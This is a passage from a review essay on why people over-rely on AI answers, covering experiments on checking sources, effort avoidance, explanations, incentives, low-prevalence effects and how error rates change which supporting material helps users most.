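| Experiment | Where the evidence was | Opened on every occasion | Never opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | Two documents in the task window | 64% (both documents) | 1% |
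| Yazan and colleagues | Any web page other than AI sources | 41% | 32% |
| Kim and colleagues | Links in the AI system's response | 15% | 61% |

The rows differ in the location of the evidence but also in other ways, such as the number of occasions (eight, six and four). Yazan and colleagues also told participants that the extension would track them, and most people who started the survey quit when asked to install it. Those who remained may have been unusually willing to check, or may have checked more because they knew they were being tracked.

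Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to whether participants checked an ordinary web page (p = .92). Those who checked selectively did not manage to focus on the chatbot's errors, because without knowing the answer they had little way to tell which responses were wrong. Participants were somewhat more likely to look elsewhere when they thought a question was difficult for the chatbot (p = .007). In their comments, 115 participants said they checked answers only under certain conditions, such as when one sounded wrong. Only 54 actually varied their use of ordinary web pages, though some participants may have varied their use of other AI systems instead.

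The counts also suggest, as a rough estimate, that at least two-thirds of the variation in checking was between people. If each question is coded as 1 when someone visited an ordinary page and 0 when they did not, the total variance is about 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.25. Only the 54 people who checked some answers but not others varied from question to question, and the variance for each of them is at most 0.30, the value for someone who checked three of the six answers. Averaged over all 199 people, the variance within people is at most (54/199) × 0.30, or about 0.08, which is about a third of the total.

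Trust in chatbots was the strongest measured predictor. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit ordinary web pages (p < .001) and more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot (p = .03). Yazan and colleagues treat trust as an attitude that people brought to the experiment, but like Irons and colleagues, they measured it only at the end. By then, people who had checked every answer could have discovered that the chatbot was wrong half the time.

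The chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the visits to ordinary web pages. Most people who checked did so through their own searches or other websites. Counting only clicks on the supplied links would have suggested that almost nobody verified anything. In other studies that let participants use outside sources, low click rates may therefore partly reflect a preference for those sources.

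### Checking in real conversations

Outside experiments, researchers can rarely see which pages people open, but they can see what people write back to a chatbot. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed two collections of conversations that users had shared or agreed to release. It paired each chatbot response with the user's next message, which gave 489,283 pairs from 98,007 conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was replying to a checkable claim or recommendation.

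An LLM sorted these replies into three types. In a checking reply, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?". In a challenging reply, the user disputed the answer or offered a correction. In an accepting reply, the user carried on with the answer without doing either. Biswas and Lin group checking and challenging as "scrutiny", which they found in 28.7% of the pairs.

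This figure is a poor measure of how many people read evidence. A user who writes "Are you sure?" is asking the same system again, while a user who silently opens a link and then moves on counts as accepting. The records don't include clicks on sources or searches elsewhere. The analysis also excludes responses that got no reply, including those where the user left to check the claim or simply believed it. Biswas and Lin didn't know which chatbot answers were correct, so the rate can't be used to measure over-reliance or under-reliance. A human coder agreed with 89% of a sample of the replies the LLM labelled as checking and 92% of those it labelled as challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the LLM missed.

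The conversations also suggest that users often have no evidence to open, a problem that comes before all three steps. Chatbots used language such as "research shows" or "experts say" in 31.9% of the responses, but included a web address in only 1.33%. The word lists used to detect such language were often wrong, and after correcting for this, Biswas and Lin estimate about 16 appeals to authority for every response with a web address. The true gap may be smaller, because links that were visible on the screen can be missing from the saved records. In the records from Perplexity, for example, about 40% of the responses that appeared to cite something had no surviving link or source.

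Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations, but differences between conversations accounted for only about a fifth of its variation. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, differences between people accounted for two-thirds or more of the variation in checking, as calculated above. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the top tenth had scrutiny in over 70% of those exchanges. Conversations with this much scrutiny were more common when users began by asking for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than when they asked for help with writing (5.2%).

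These differences between topics qualify the conclusion that checking depends mainly on the user. Yazan and colleagues asked only factual questions, all difficult for a chatbot, so their participants had little reason to treat one answer differently from another. The same person might check a computer command but accept a suggested sentence for an email without checking it. Biswas and Lin do not say which conversations came from the same user, so their results can't separate the effect of the user from the effect of the topic.

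An answer's wording seems to have little influence on whether people question it. When a chatbot expressed uncertainty, users were only slightly more likely to check the answer (by a factor of 1.10 relative to accepting it) or challenge it (1.04). Biswas and Lin also tried to predict users' replies from features of the response, such as links, hedges and claims of confidence. Their predictions scored 0.551, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the topic, the kind of request and the position in the conversation did slightly better, at 0.592, but both sets of features left most of the differences in users' replies unexplained.

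### After people open the evidence

Opening a source does not guarantee a better decision. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who clicked a link still accepted most of the wrong answers. In the study by Warren and colleagues, participants marked what they had based each decision on. In the group that received no explanation, 83% of participants opened both documents for every claim, but the group marked the evidence as a basis for only 67.8% of decisions. In at least 15% of this group's decisions, then, people had opened both documents but did not mark the evidence. They may have skimmed the documents, failed to understand them or found them irrelevant.

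In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the number of ordinary web pages people visited did not predict whether they answered correctly (p = .66), even when the chatbot was wrong (p = .59). This may be largely because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflicted, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question asked which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but Wikipedia's list of countries with high biodiversity put Venezuela ahead of it. A participant could therefore check the chatbot's wrong answer, find support for it and become more confident in the error. Web searches would probably help more with questions on which reliable sources agree.

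People who knew more about chatbots were no more likely to check, but they were more often right when the chatbot was wrong (p = .01). Yazan and colleagues measured this knowledge by asking how familiar people were with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt". They suggest that people who know more are better at judging what they find when they check.

Participants who visited more AI sources, such as other chatbots or AI search summaries, were right more often. Yazan and colleagues take this as a reason to check a chatbot's answer with another AI tool. But a given person was no more accurate on questions where they used more AI sources than usual (p = .98), so people who consult several AI systems may simply be better at this kind of task.

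People can also misjudge the evidence itself. Warren and colleagues removed source names from their documents so that participants could not rely on familiar ones. Many participants complained and tried to judge a document's reliability by its format, its language and, most often, its use of statistics. One usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although no document named its source. Numbers seem to have made a document look respectable to this participant, but a misleading document can easily include numbers too.

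Showing that people understood the evidence and still preferred the AI answer is harder, because researchers would need to know what people had understood before deciding. The results for the warm chatbot are suggestive. When the chatbots were wrong, people had about twice the odds of agreeing with the warm one as with the neutral one (p = .03), although the chatbot's style had no detectable effect on how often they checked. Yazan and colleagues think that people who found conflicting sources decided based on the friendly tone. But they did not record what participants had found, and the two groups' accuracy did not differ reliably when the chatbot was wrong (p = .35).

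Blanchard and colleagues describe more direct evidence from a study by Liu and colleagues, in which 77 people answered quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with an LLM whose responses contained planted misinformation. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start before understanding the task. Some also hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it. They had apparently noticed that something might be wrong, so another link might not have changed their decision.

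## Is avoiding effort the cause?

People who don't open the evidence save themselves work. Irons and colleagues suspect a similar motive in people who opened an explanation and still accepted a wrong answer. Their hypothesis is that over-reliance comes from effort avoidance, which means choosing the response that takes less mental work when checking is demanding. There is good evidence that people dislike mental work, but much less evidence that this dislike makes them accept wrong answers.

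### The dislike of mental work

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work": if two actions bring the same reward, animals and people learn to choose the one that takes less work. Almost all the evidence came from physical work until *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) tested whether the law also holds for thinking.

In their first experiment, 43 people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards. Each card showed a number in one of two colours. For one colour, the person had to say whether the number was below five, and for the other, whether it was even. In one deck the colour usually stayed the same from card to card, while in the other it usually changed, which forced people to keep switching tasks. The researchers did not tell participants about this difference. Participants chose the easier deck 68% of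 the time.

Kool and colleagues ruled out several other reasons for this preference. Participants could not have hoped to finish sooner, because they believed the session would last an hour whatever they chose. Avoiding mistakes was not the whole reason, since the 14 people who made more mistakes with the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. The 12 people who said they never noticed a difference between the decks chose the easier one 71% of the time. In another experiment, people preferred subtraction problems that did not require carrying a digit (73% of choices).

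The preference was moderate and varied between people. Nine of the 16 participants in the subtraction experiment showed no statistically reliable preference. People could also do the task properly with either deck, whereas someone who skips a check runs a higher risk of error. The experiments therefore show that people tend to avoid mental effort, but not that they will give up accuracy to do so. Kool and colleagues also found that the avoidance depended on incentives, so a large enough reward might overcome it.

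### Mazes, explanations and bonuses

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of doing a task themselves or verifying the AI's answer against those of relying on the AI. Over-reliance would then be a strategic choice, though not always a conscious one, and designers could reduce it by making answers easier to check or correct answers more valuable.

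They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw an explanation that showed the AI's path through the maze, either highlighted on the maze or written as directions such as "left, up, right". When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so checking the path against the maze would always reveal the error.

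| Study | What the researchers varied | New participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size of the maze (10×10, 25×25 or 50×50), with or without a highlighted path | 340 | Without a path, over-reliance was higher on medium mazes than on small ones. The path reduced it only on large mazes. |
| 2 | Written path instead of a highlighted one | 170 | Over-reliance was higher with the written path, on both medium and large mazes. |
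| 3 | Path that stopped, or turned blue, where it crossed a wall | 31 | Nobody accepted a wrong suggestion when the path turned blue. |
| 4 | Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus. |
| 5 | Pay that people would give up in return for an explanation | 76 | People gave up more on medium mazes than on small ones, and more for a highlighted path than for a written one. |

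The first study illustrates the account with mazes. A small maze is so easy to solve that a highlighted path saves almost no effort. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but following a highlighted path to see whether it crosses a wall is quick, so the path makes checking much more attractive. The path also raised accuracy on large mazes, so people did not just become suspicious of every suggestion. The researchers had expected it to help on medium mazes too, but it made no detectable difference.

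Over-reliance was about the same with a written path as with no explanation. This is some evidence against the idea that people trust an answer more whenever it comes with an explanation. But the written path was a list of directions, without fluent prose or an argument, so an LLM's explanation could still increase trust.

The first three studies do not isolate effort, because they changed how well people could check an answer as well as how much work checking took. A person who tries hard to solve a large maze may still fail, and someone who sees a path turn blue at a wall can notice the error without deliberate effort. Only 15 people saw the blue path, too few to conclude that over-reliance can always be reduced to zero.

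The bonus study is a cleaner test because only the reward changed. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents rather than 1 cent, so some of their over-reliance must have come from not wanting to do the work. Each participant worked for both bonuses, one after the other, which may have exaggerated the effect by making the 1-cent mazes seem hardly worth the effort.

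A cost-benefit account can become hard to disprove, because if an explanation fails to reduce over-reliance, a researcher can always say that it did not save enough effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the results of Bansal and colleagues in this way, suggesting that judging reviews was too easy and that the explanations for the law-school questions were too complicated. Their fifth study partly answers this objection, because it measured the value of explanations separately. Participants could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with the suggestion and an explanation for fewer credits. The software adjusted the lower payment after each choice to find out how much pay they would give up for an explanation.

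People gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted path than for a written one, in line with the lower over-reliance in the second study. They also gave up about 17 credits more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on small ones. In the first study, though, the highlighted path did not detectably reduce over-reliance for either maze size. People can evidently value an explanation for making a task easier even when it doesn't help them catch more of the AI's errors.

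### When checking pays

If checking has a cost, skipping a check can be reasonable. The rule for when to leave an answer open and look further applies here too, if a check costs k and always reveals the truth. With p again the probability that the answer is correct, and a cost of 1 for either mistake, checking pays only if

k < 1 − p and k < p

When the AI is right more than half the time, 1 − p is the smaller of the two limits, so the person should check only if the effort of checking is less than the chance that the answer is wrong. This limit is 0.3 for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 0.02 for one that is right 98% of the time, because at 98% a person would have to make 50 checks on average to catch one error. A person who skips checks that take more effort than this will accept every wrong answer, which is the most over-reliance F can measure, but their effort and losses from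 errors will add up to less than those of someone who checks everything. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad, the limit at 98% rises to 0.18.

Real checks are imperfect. A person who checks still accepts a share F of the wrong answers and rejects a share 1 − H of the correct ones. Compared with accepting everything, checking then pays if

k < (1 − p)(1 − F) − p(1 − H)

The first term is the benefit of catching errors, and the second is the harm from rejecting correct answers. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with the full article had an H of about 0.91 and an F of about 0.26, and 70% of the answers were correct. The limit is therefore about 0.16, roughly half the limit for a perfect check.

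The same figures can be used to estimate how long people spent checking for each error they avoided. Accepting every answer would have been right 70% of the time. People with the full article were right 85.7% of the time and took 45.8 seconds per answer, so they spent 45.8/0.157 seconds, or almost five minutes, per error avoided. The equivalent time was a little over four minutes with passages and a little under four with explanations. These are rough estimates, since the recorded times cover only correct judgements. Five minutes is a short time to spend if the error would otherwise enter a medical database, but a long time if the reader is only mildly curious about the answer.

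If the AI were right 98% of the time and the full-article group's H and F stayed the same, checking would do harm even if it took no effort. Out of 100 answers, people would catch about 1.5 of the 2 wrong ones but reject about 9 correct ones. A sensible checker would then require stronger evidence before rejecting an answer.

The rule also helps in judging the bonus study. Suggestions were wrong about a fifth of the time, so a perfect check was worth about 0.2 cents when the bonus was 1 cent and about 10 cents when it was 50 cents. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants in their other studies $4 for 20 minutes. At that rate, 0.2 cents pays for less than a second of work and 10 cents for about half a minute, so people who hurried through the 1-cent mazes were responding sensibly to the bonus.

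People also checked answers for reasons other than money. In the first three studies, a correct answer earned nothing extra, so someone who cared only about pay would have accepted every suggestion. But over-reliance was lower on small mazes than on medium ones, which suggests that people checked when it was easy. Some apparently wanted to do the task properly or enjoyed solving mazes.

### Effort and the choice between accepting and rejecting

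In the maze task, accepting the AI's suggestion was easier than rejecting it, because a person who rejected it still had to find the right exit among the other three, or guess. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants clicked either a tick or a cross, and the only further step in both cases was the same confidence rating, so someone who only wanted to save effort had no reason to prefer the tick.

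Effort avoidance can explain why people skip a check, but not whether they then accept or reject the answer. It predicts over-reliance only if people also presume that the answer is right. They might presume this from past experience with AI systems or from reading in an explanation that the answer is correct. If they instead presumed that an answer was wrong until something confirmed it, avoiding effort would produce under-reliance.

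People with passages and people with explanations reported almost the same workload despite their very different acceptance rates, but this does not rule out avoiding effort as the cause. The workload score averages ratings of mental demand, effort, frustration and success. It reflects only the work people did, so a person who skips a demanding check will report a low workload. People with explanations were also faster, so they may well have done less work.

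The group with the full article provides a better test. Searching an article was the slowest and most laborious way to check, so if effort were the main cause of over-reliance, this group should have accepted the most wrong answers. By the earlier calculation, it accepted about 26% of them, compared with 60% for the group with explanations. The comparison is somewhat biased against the effort hypothesis, because Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which people never opened the PDF, and these people may have been the most determined to avoid work.

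It is also unclear what effort the people with explanations could have avoided, since they had no access to the article. They could think harder about the explanation and look for contradictions, but if it didn't mention camera traps, more effort would not have helped them learn that the scientists used any.

Irons and colleagues suggested effort avoidance as the cause because acceptance rose with explanations mainly for lists and summaries, which are harder to check than a place name. But people with passages accepted fewer of these answers than people with the full article did, so difficulty alone does not lead people to accept answers. It fits the results better to say that difficulty makes people stop checking, and they then decide based on the material in front of them. An explanation usually supports accepting the answer, while passages that leave a gap favour rejecting it.

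Effort more clearly affects whether people look at evidence at all. Far more people opened documents in the task window than followed links to other pages, where they would have had to find the relevant part themselves. Effort may therefore explain much of the over-reliance among people who never look at a source, but less of it among those who do.

### Persuasion and inferred accuracy

If explanations persuade people, errors should persist even among people who make the effort to check the evidence. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues, for example, judged every cited passage, yet mostly gave up a correct answer when a passage seemed to support wrong advice. Either the evidence had misled them or they had misread it, so a bonus for working harder might not have helped.

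Irons and colleagues propose that people come to trust an AI system because they have accepted most of its answers, an idea called inferred accuracy. This could work together with effort avoidance, which needs people to presume that the AI is usually right. Under the rule for when checking is worthwhile, a person who comes to believe that the AI is right 95% of the time instead of 70% should become much less willing to check. The belief would then be self-confirming, because people who don't check rarely discover errors.

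If this is what happens, people should accept answers more often as a session goes on, and the groups should differ little on the first few answers. Analyzing the answers in the order people judged them could test this.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, propose a broader explanation. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, thinking done outside the brain by an AI system. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for cases where people adopt the AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both their intuition and their deliberation.

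Three experiments tested 1,372 people on a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. The researchers secretly controlled whether the AI assistant was right. According to accounts of the results, people followed 92.7% of the correct advice and 79.8% of the faulty advice. Treated as H and F, these rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −1.1, so people strongly tended to accept advice and barely told good advice from bad.

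Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, summarise two further findings from this work. People who consulted an assistant that was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. If people accepted wrong advice only to save effort, a large enough incentive should stop them. Effort may still play a part, because an incentive can reduce over-reliance without eliminating it, and small payments may not make people think much harder.

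The rise in confidence is also ambiguous. People who believe that the AI is usually right can reasonably be confident in an answer they have not examined, even when they know they skipped the check. Cognitive surrender is also more a description of behaviour than a cause. A person might adopt an answer with minimal scrutiny to save effort, because the wording is convincing, or because the AI has been right before.

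### When people can say "I don't know"

Most experiments force people to accept an answer or replace it, but Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that an LLM would probably get wrong, and their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Participants typed their answers, and the researchers counted a blank, random typing or an admission of ignorance as "I don't know".

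In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined only 6%. In a repeat with prepared AI responses, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the next three experiments, half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

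| | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

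Effort avoidance alone does not easily explain these results. Leaving the box blank took the least work, but in Studies 2 and 3, people without money at stake asked the AI about more than five of the six questions on average, read its response and typed an answer. They also did not use "I don't know" to avoid work, which is a risk when designers give users a "cannot tell" button. A cost-benefit account could still fit if people prefer giving an answer to giving none, because copying the AI's answer is an easy way to do that.

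Putting money at stake helped only in part. In Studies 3 and 4, it raised the share of "I don't know" responses among people with AI by about 6 percentage points, closing about a fifth of the gap to people without AI. In Study 2, it made no reliable difference to that share. In all three studies, people with AI gave more correct answers when money was at stake, recovering roughly a third of the accuracy they had lost. Where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with money at stake consulted it less often (4.9 times instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3).

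These improvements suggest that some over-reliance comes from a lack of motivation, as Vasconcelos and colleagues would predict. The size of the remaining gap is less informative, because 10 cents is a small reward and nobody tested larger ones. The payments rewarded correct answers, but they also penalised errors, which gave people a reason to be more cautious. Among people without AI in Study 3, "I don't know" responses rose from 32% to 41% while accuracy hardly changed, which looks like caution rather than extra effort.

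Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants cannot have been delegating sensibly to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants could not easily have known this. Under the payment rule, a person should answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, and people with AI in Study 2 rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 when money was at stake. If that rating is read as a probability, they expected to gain about 4.7 cents per question, but they lost about 6.4 cents. Answering was consistent with their confidence, but their confidence was too high. The researchers say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses would fall as much if the AI were usually right.

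Without money at stake, people with AI gave about a third as many correct answers as people without it. Many people with AI must therefore have typed a wrong suggestion when they could have remembered or guessed the right answer. They might have trusted the AI over a hazy memory, or never tried to remember. The experiments do not show which happened, because the researchers did not ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. The AI evidently did not need a long, persuasive argument to mislead people, because the researchers had told it to answer briefly.

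### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Counting how many wrong answers people accept cannot show whether they accept them to avoid effort. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) says that such measures cannot distinguish "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance". An experiment would have to change how much effort checking takes, keep the answers and evidence the same, and record what people read before they decide.

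The capercaillie task could be adapted to test whether avoiding effort is the cause. All participants would have the full article, so everyone would have the evidence needed to catch an error. For half of them, the article would open at the paragraph that settles the question, and the others would have to find it. Half of each group would also see an LLM's explanation in favour of the answer. Researchers could add a bonus for correct judgements, which should be the same for acceptances and rejections so that it does not favour either button. The competing explanations for misplaced reliance predict different results in this experiment.

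| Change to the experiment | Effort avoidance | Persuasion | Inferred accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decisive paragraph is easy to find | People accept far fewer wrong answers | Many who read the paragraph still accept wrong answers | People who already trust the AI may still not look |
| Correct judgements earn a larger bonus | People check more and accept fewer wrong answers | Little change among people who already read the evidence | Little change while people believe the AI is nearly always right |
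| Participants learn that most of the answers are wrong | People reject answers they have not checked | People still accept answers with convincing explanations | Acceptance falls from the first answer |
| Only some of the answers have explanations | More errors wherever checking takes more work | More errors only on answers with explanations | More errors on the other answers too |

Telling participants that most answers are wrong would be an especially useful test, because the effort hypothesis depends on people presuming that answers are right. Someone who wants to avoid work should now click the cross without looking. If people still clicked the tick whenever an explanation defended the answer, saving effort could not be the reason, since clicking the cross would be just as easy and more likely to be correct.

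According to the combined account, people stop checking when it is difficult and take their answer from the explanation. If so, explanations should greatly increase over-reliance when the decisive paragraph is hard to find, and barely increase it when the paragraph is already on the screen. If explanations increased over-reliance as much in both cases, even among people who could point to the paragraph afterwards, making evidence easier to reach would not be enough to prevent the errors.

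## Why is the right level of reliance hard to reach?

A person who meets the 70% target set by Irons and colleagues is calibrated on average, because they accept answers as often as the AI is right. Appropriate reliance is harder because it requires them to accept each correct answer and reject each wrong one.

A person's reliance is calibrated on average if they wrongly accept as many answers as they wrongly reject, even if both numbers are large. If an AI is right 98% of the time, a person who accepts 98% of its answers at random meets this standard, but catches only one wrong answer in 50.

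An AI's overall accuracy can help a person decide how readily to accept its answers (the criterion, c), but it doesn't show which answers are wrong, because the figure is the same for every answer. To tell correct answers from wrong ones more reliably (a higher d′), the person needs information that differs between them, such as a paragraph about camera traps. Confidence scores can have the same limitation. If a system gave every answer a score of 98% and was right 98% of the time, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find an error.

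### How the error rate changes which material is best

By the earlier calculation, people with passages had an H of 0.84 and an F of 0.19, and people with explanations had an H of 0.98 and an F of 0.60. If these rates stayed the same while the AI's error rate fell to 2%, people's accuracy would be 84% with passages (0.98 × 0.84 + 0.02 × 0.81) and 97% with explanations (0.98 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.40).

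| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Full article | Three passages | LLM explanation | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 83% | 81% | 70% |
| 10% | 89% | 84% | 92% | 90% |
| 2% | 91% | 84% | 97% | 98% |

People with explanations do better on correct answers by about 14 percentage points, and people with passages do better on wrong answers by about 40. If p is the share of answers that are correct, these advantages balance when 0.14p = 0.40(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.74. People with passages are then more accurate overall once more than about 26% of the answers are wrong. This threshold is imprecise, because the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly when 30% of the answers were wrong, and the true value could be above 30%.

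Accuracy counts accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a correct one as equal mistakes, which can be misleading when errors are rare. If 20 out of 1,000 answers were wrong, people with passages would accept about 4 wrong answers and reject about 155 correct ones. People with explanations would accept about 12 wrong answers and reject about 19 correct ones. Passages would thus prevent 8 wrong acceptances but lead to 136 more rejections of correct answers. They would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong answer were more than about 17 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one. If 10% of answers were wrong, about 3 times as harmful would be enough.

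If 2% of the answers were wrong, people with explanations would accept about 97% of all answers, one point below the 98% target, while people with passages would accept 83%. Explanations would seem almost ideal if we looked only at acceptance rates, even though people with explanations would still accept 60% of the wrong answers.

### Would people check in the same way if errors were rarer?

All these figures assume that H and F do not depend on the error rate. Irons and colleagues tested only one error rate, so we don't know whether this is true.

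*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) varied the reliability of an automated adviser that was not an LLM. The 193 participants chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 simulated missions. The adviser gave accurate information and the right recommendation on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. The display also showed more or less detail about the adviser's calculations. With the more detailed display, people rejected 76% of wrong recommendations from the less reliable adviser but only 65% from the more reliable one. Reliability made no detectable difference with the less detailed display, or overall (p = .11). The study is therefore only weak evidence that people accept a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

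The evidence from visual search is stronger. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and say whether it is there. A target is like a wrong AI answer, so missing one is like over-reliance. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Experience does not remove the problem, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

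*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to say there was no target (by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other images did not reliably change. This estimate of the shift may be too high, because the smaller studies tended to report the most extreme results.

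If people responded to rare AI errors in the same way, they would be more inclined to accept answers, and the gap between passages and explanations could disappear. If people with passages moved their cut-off one standard deviation towards acceptance and their d′ stayed the same, their H would rise to 0.98 and their F to 0.55, close to the rates of the group with explanations. Their accuracy at 2% errors would then also be about 97%.

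Such a shift can be sensible. With 2% errors and a d′ of 1.87, the value for passages, a person who only wants to be right as often as possible should accept about seven of every eight wrong answers, because errors are so rare that most suspicious-looking answers are correct. A more accurate AI could still reduce the number of errors people accept. Out of 1,000 answers, people with passages would accept about 58 wrong ones at 30% errors, but only 11 at 2% errors, even with an F of 0.55. The shift is a problem mainly where errors are harmful enough that people should remain strict.

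People may also stop paying attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. If mind wandering is the main cause of misses, as they claim in their title, telling people to be stricter may not help much. A similar problem in automation research is complacency, in which operators monitor a machine too little and miss its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites evidence that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. In one study it cites, people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually.

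### People seldom learn which answers were wrong

To decide sensibly how often to accept an AI's answers, a person must know roughly how often the AI is wrong. Outside experiments, people who accept a wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without this information. Participants answered 30 questions about topics such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser (usually an LLM), and could then change their answers. The researchers controlled whether the adviser argued for correct or wrong answers. Only some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

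With this feedback, a consistently helpful LLM persuaded people 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two LLMs as equally persuasive. People tended to rely on the LLM from the beginning rather than start out sceptical and gradually learn to trust a good one. They relied on it less only after evidence that it was wrong.

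People learned from feedback how often the adviser was right, but they did not reliably learn to recognise a wrong argument. In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback. For 24 of them, the LLM argued for the correct answer in the first four conversations and for a wrong answer in the fifth. It still persuaded these students more often than chance in the fifth conversation (p < .001), although the group was small. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that arguments for the truth were more persuasive than arguments for a falsehood.

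These participants had no source to consult and were asked to avoid outside help. The questions were also hard. Average accuracy in a pilot study was 47%, and guessing would give 50%. People with an article to check could do better because they would find some of the errors themselves.

But people who learn about the AI only from their own checks can still misjudge its error rate. In the study by Irons and colleagues, about 30% of the answers were wrong. If participants had counted every answer they rejected as an AI error, those with explanations would have estimated an error rate of 13.5%, and those with passages 35%. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, and H and F were unchanged, people with passages would reject about 17% of the answers and so overestimate the error rate more than eightfold.

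A person's confidence in a check may not reveal the mistake either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote code. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at detecting defects varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect.

Feedback can also make rare errors harder to catch. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards answering "no target" in studies that told people after every trial whether they were right (p = .034). When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Similarly, if an AI is wrong 2% of the time, someone who gets feedback on every answer will be told, on average, 49 times in 50 that the AI was right. They would know its average accuracy better but might become less likely to notice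 the next error. Caruso and colleagues found no such effect when people got a summary after each block of trials, but all six relevant estimates came from one publication.

### One average can cover very different answers

Even people who know how accurate an AI system is on average may rely on it too much or too little for a particular question, because AI systems are better at some kinds of question than others. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 LLMs on six sets of questions. The models were right 79% of the time overall, but only 59% on logical reasoning problems from the LSAT.

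Suppose an AI is right about 98% of place names and 60% of summaries, and a user sees equal numbers of both, so the average is 79%. If either mistake counts as a loss of 1 and the effort of checking is measured on the same scale, the earlier rule for when a perfect check is worthwhile gives an effort limit of 0.02 for place names and 0.4 for summaries. A user who knows only the average would apply a limit of 0.21 to both. If each check takes 0.1 of effort, this user will waste effort checking place names. If each takes 0.3, they will skip summaries they should check.

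People need a lot of feedback to learn a separate error rate for each kind of answer. If an AI gets 2% of place names wrong, a person who finds out whether 50 of them are right has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no errors, and may conclude that the AI never gets place names wrong.

### What models know and what people think they know

An LLM's own confidence could help people decide which answers to doubt, if it varied with correctness and they could see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared three models' internal confidence with people's impressions of their answers. They calculated internal confidence from the probabilities a model gave to possible answers, or to its own answer being true, which users do not normally see. The 301 participants read an LLM's explanation for each answer and estimated the chance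 that the answer was correct.

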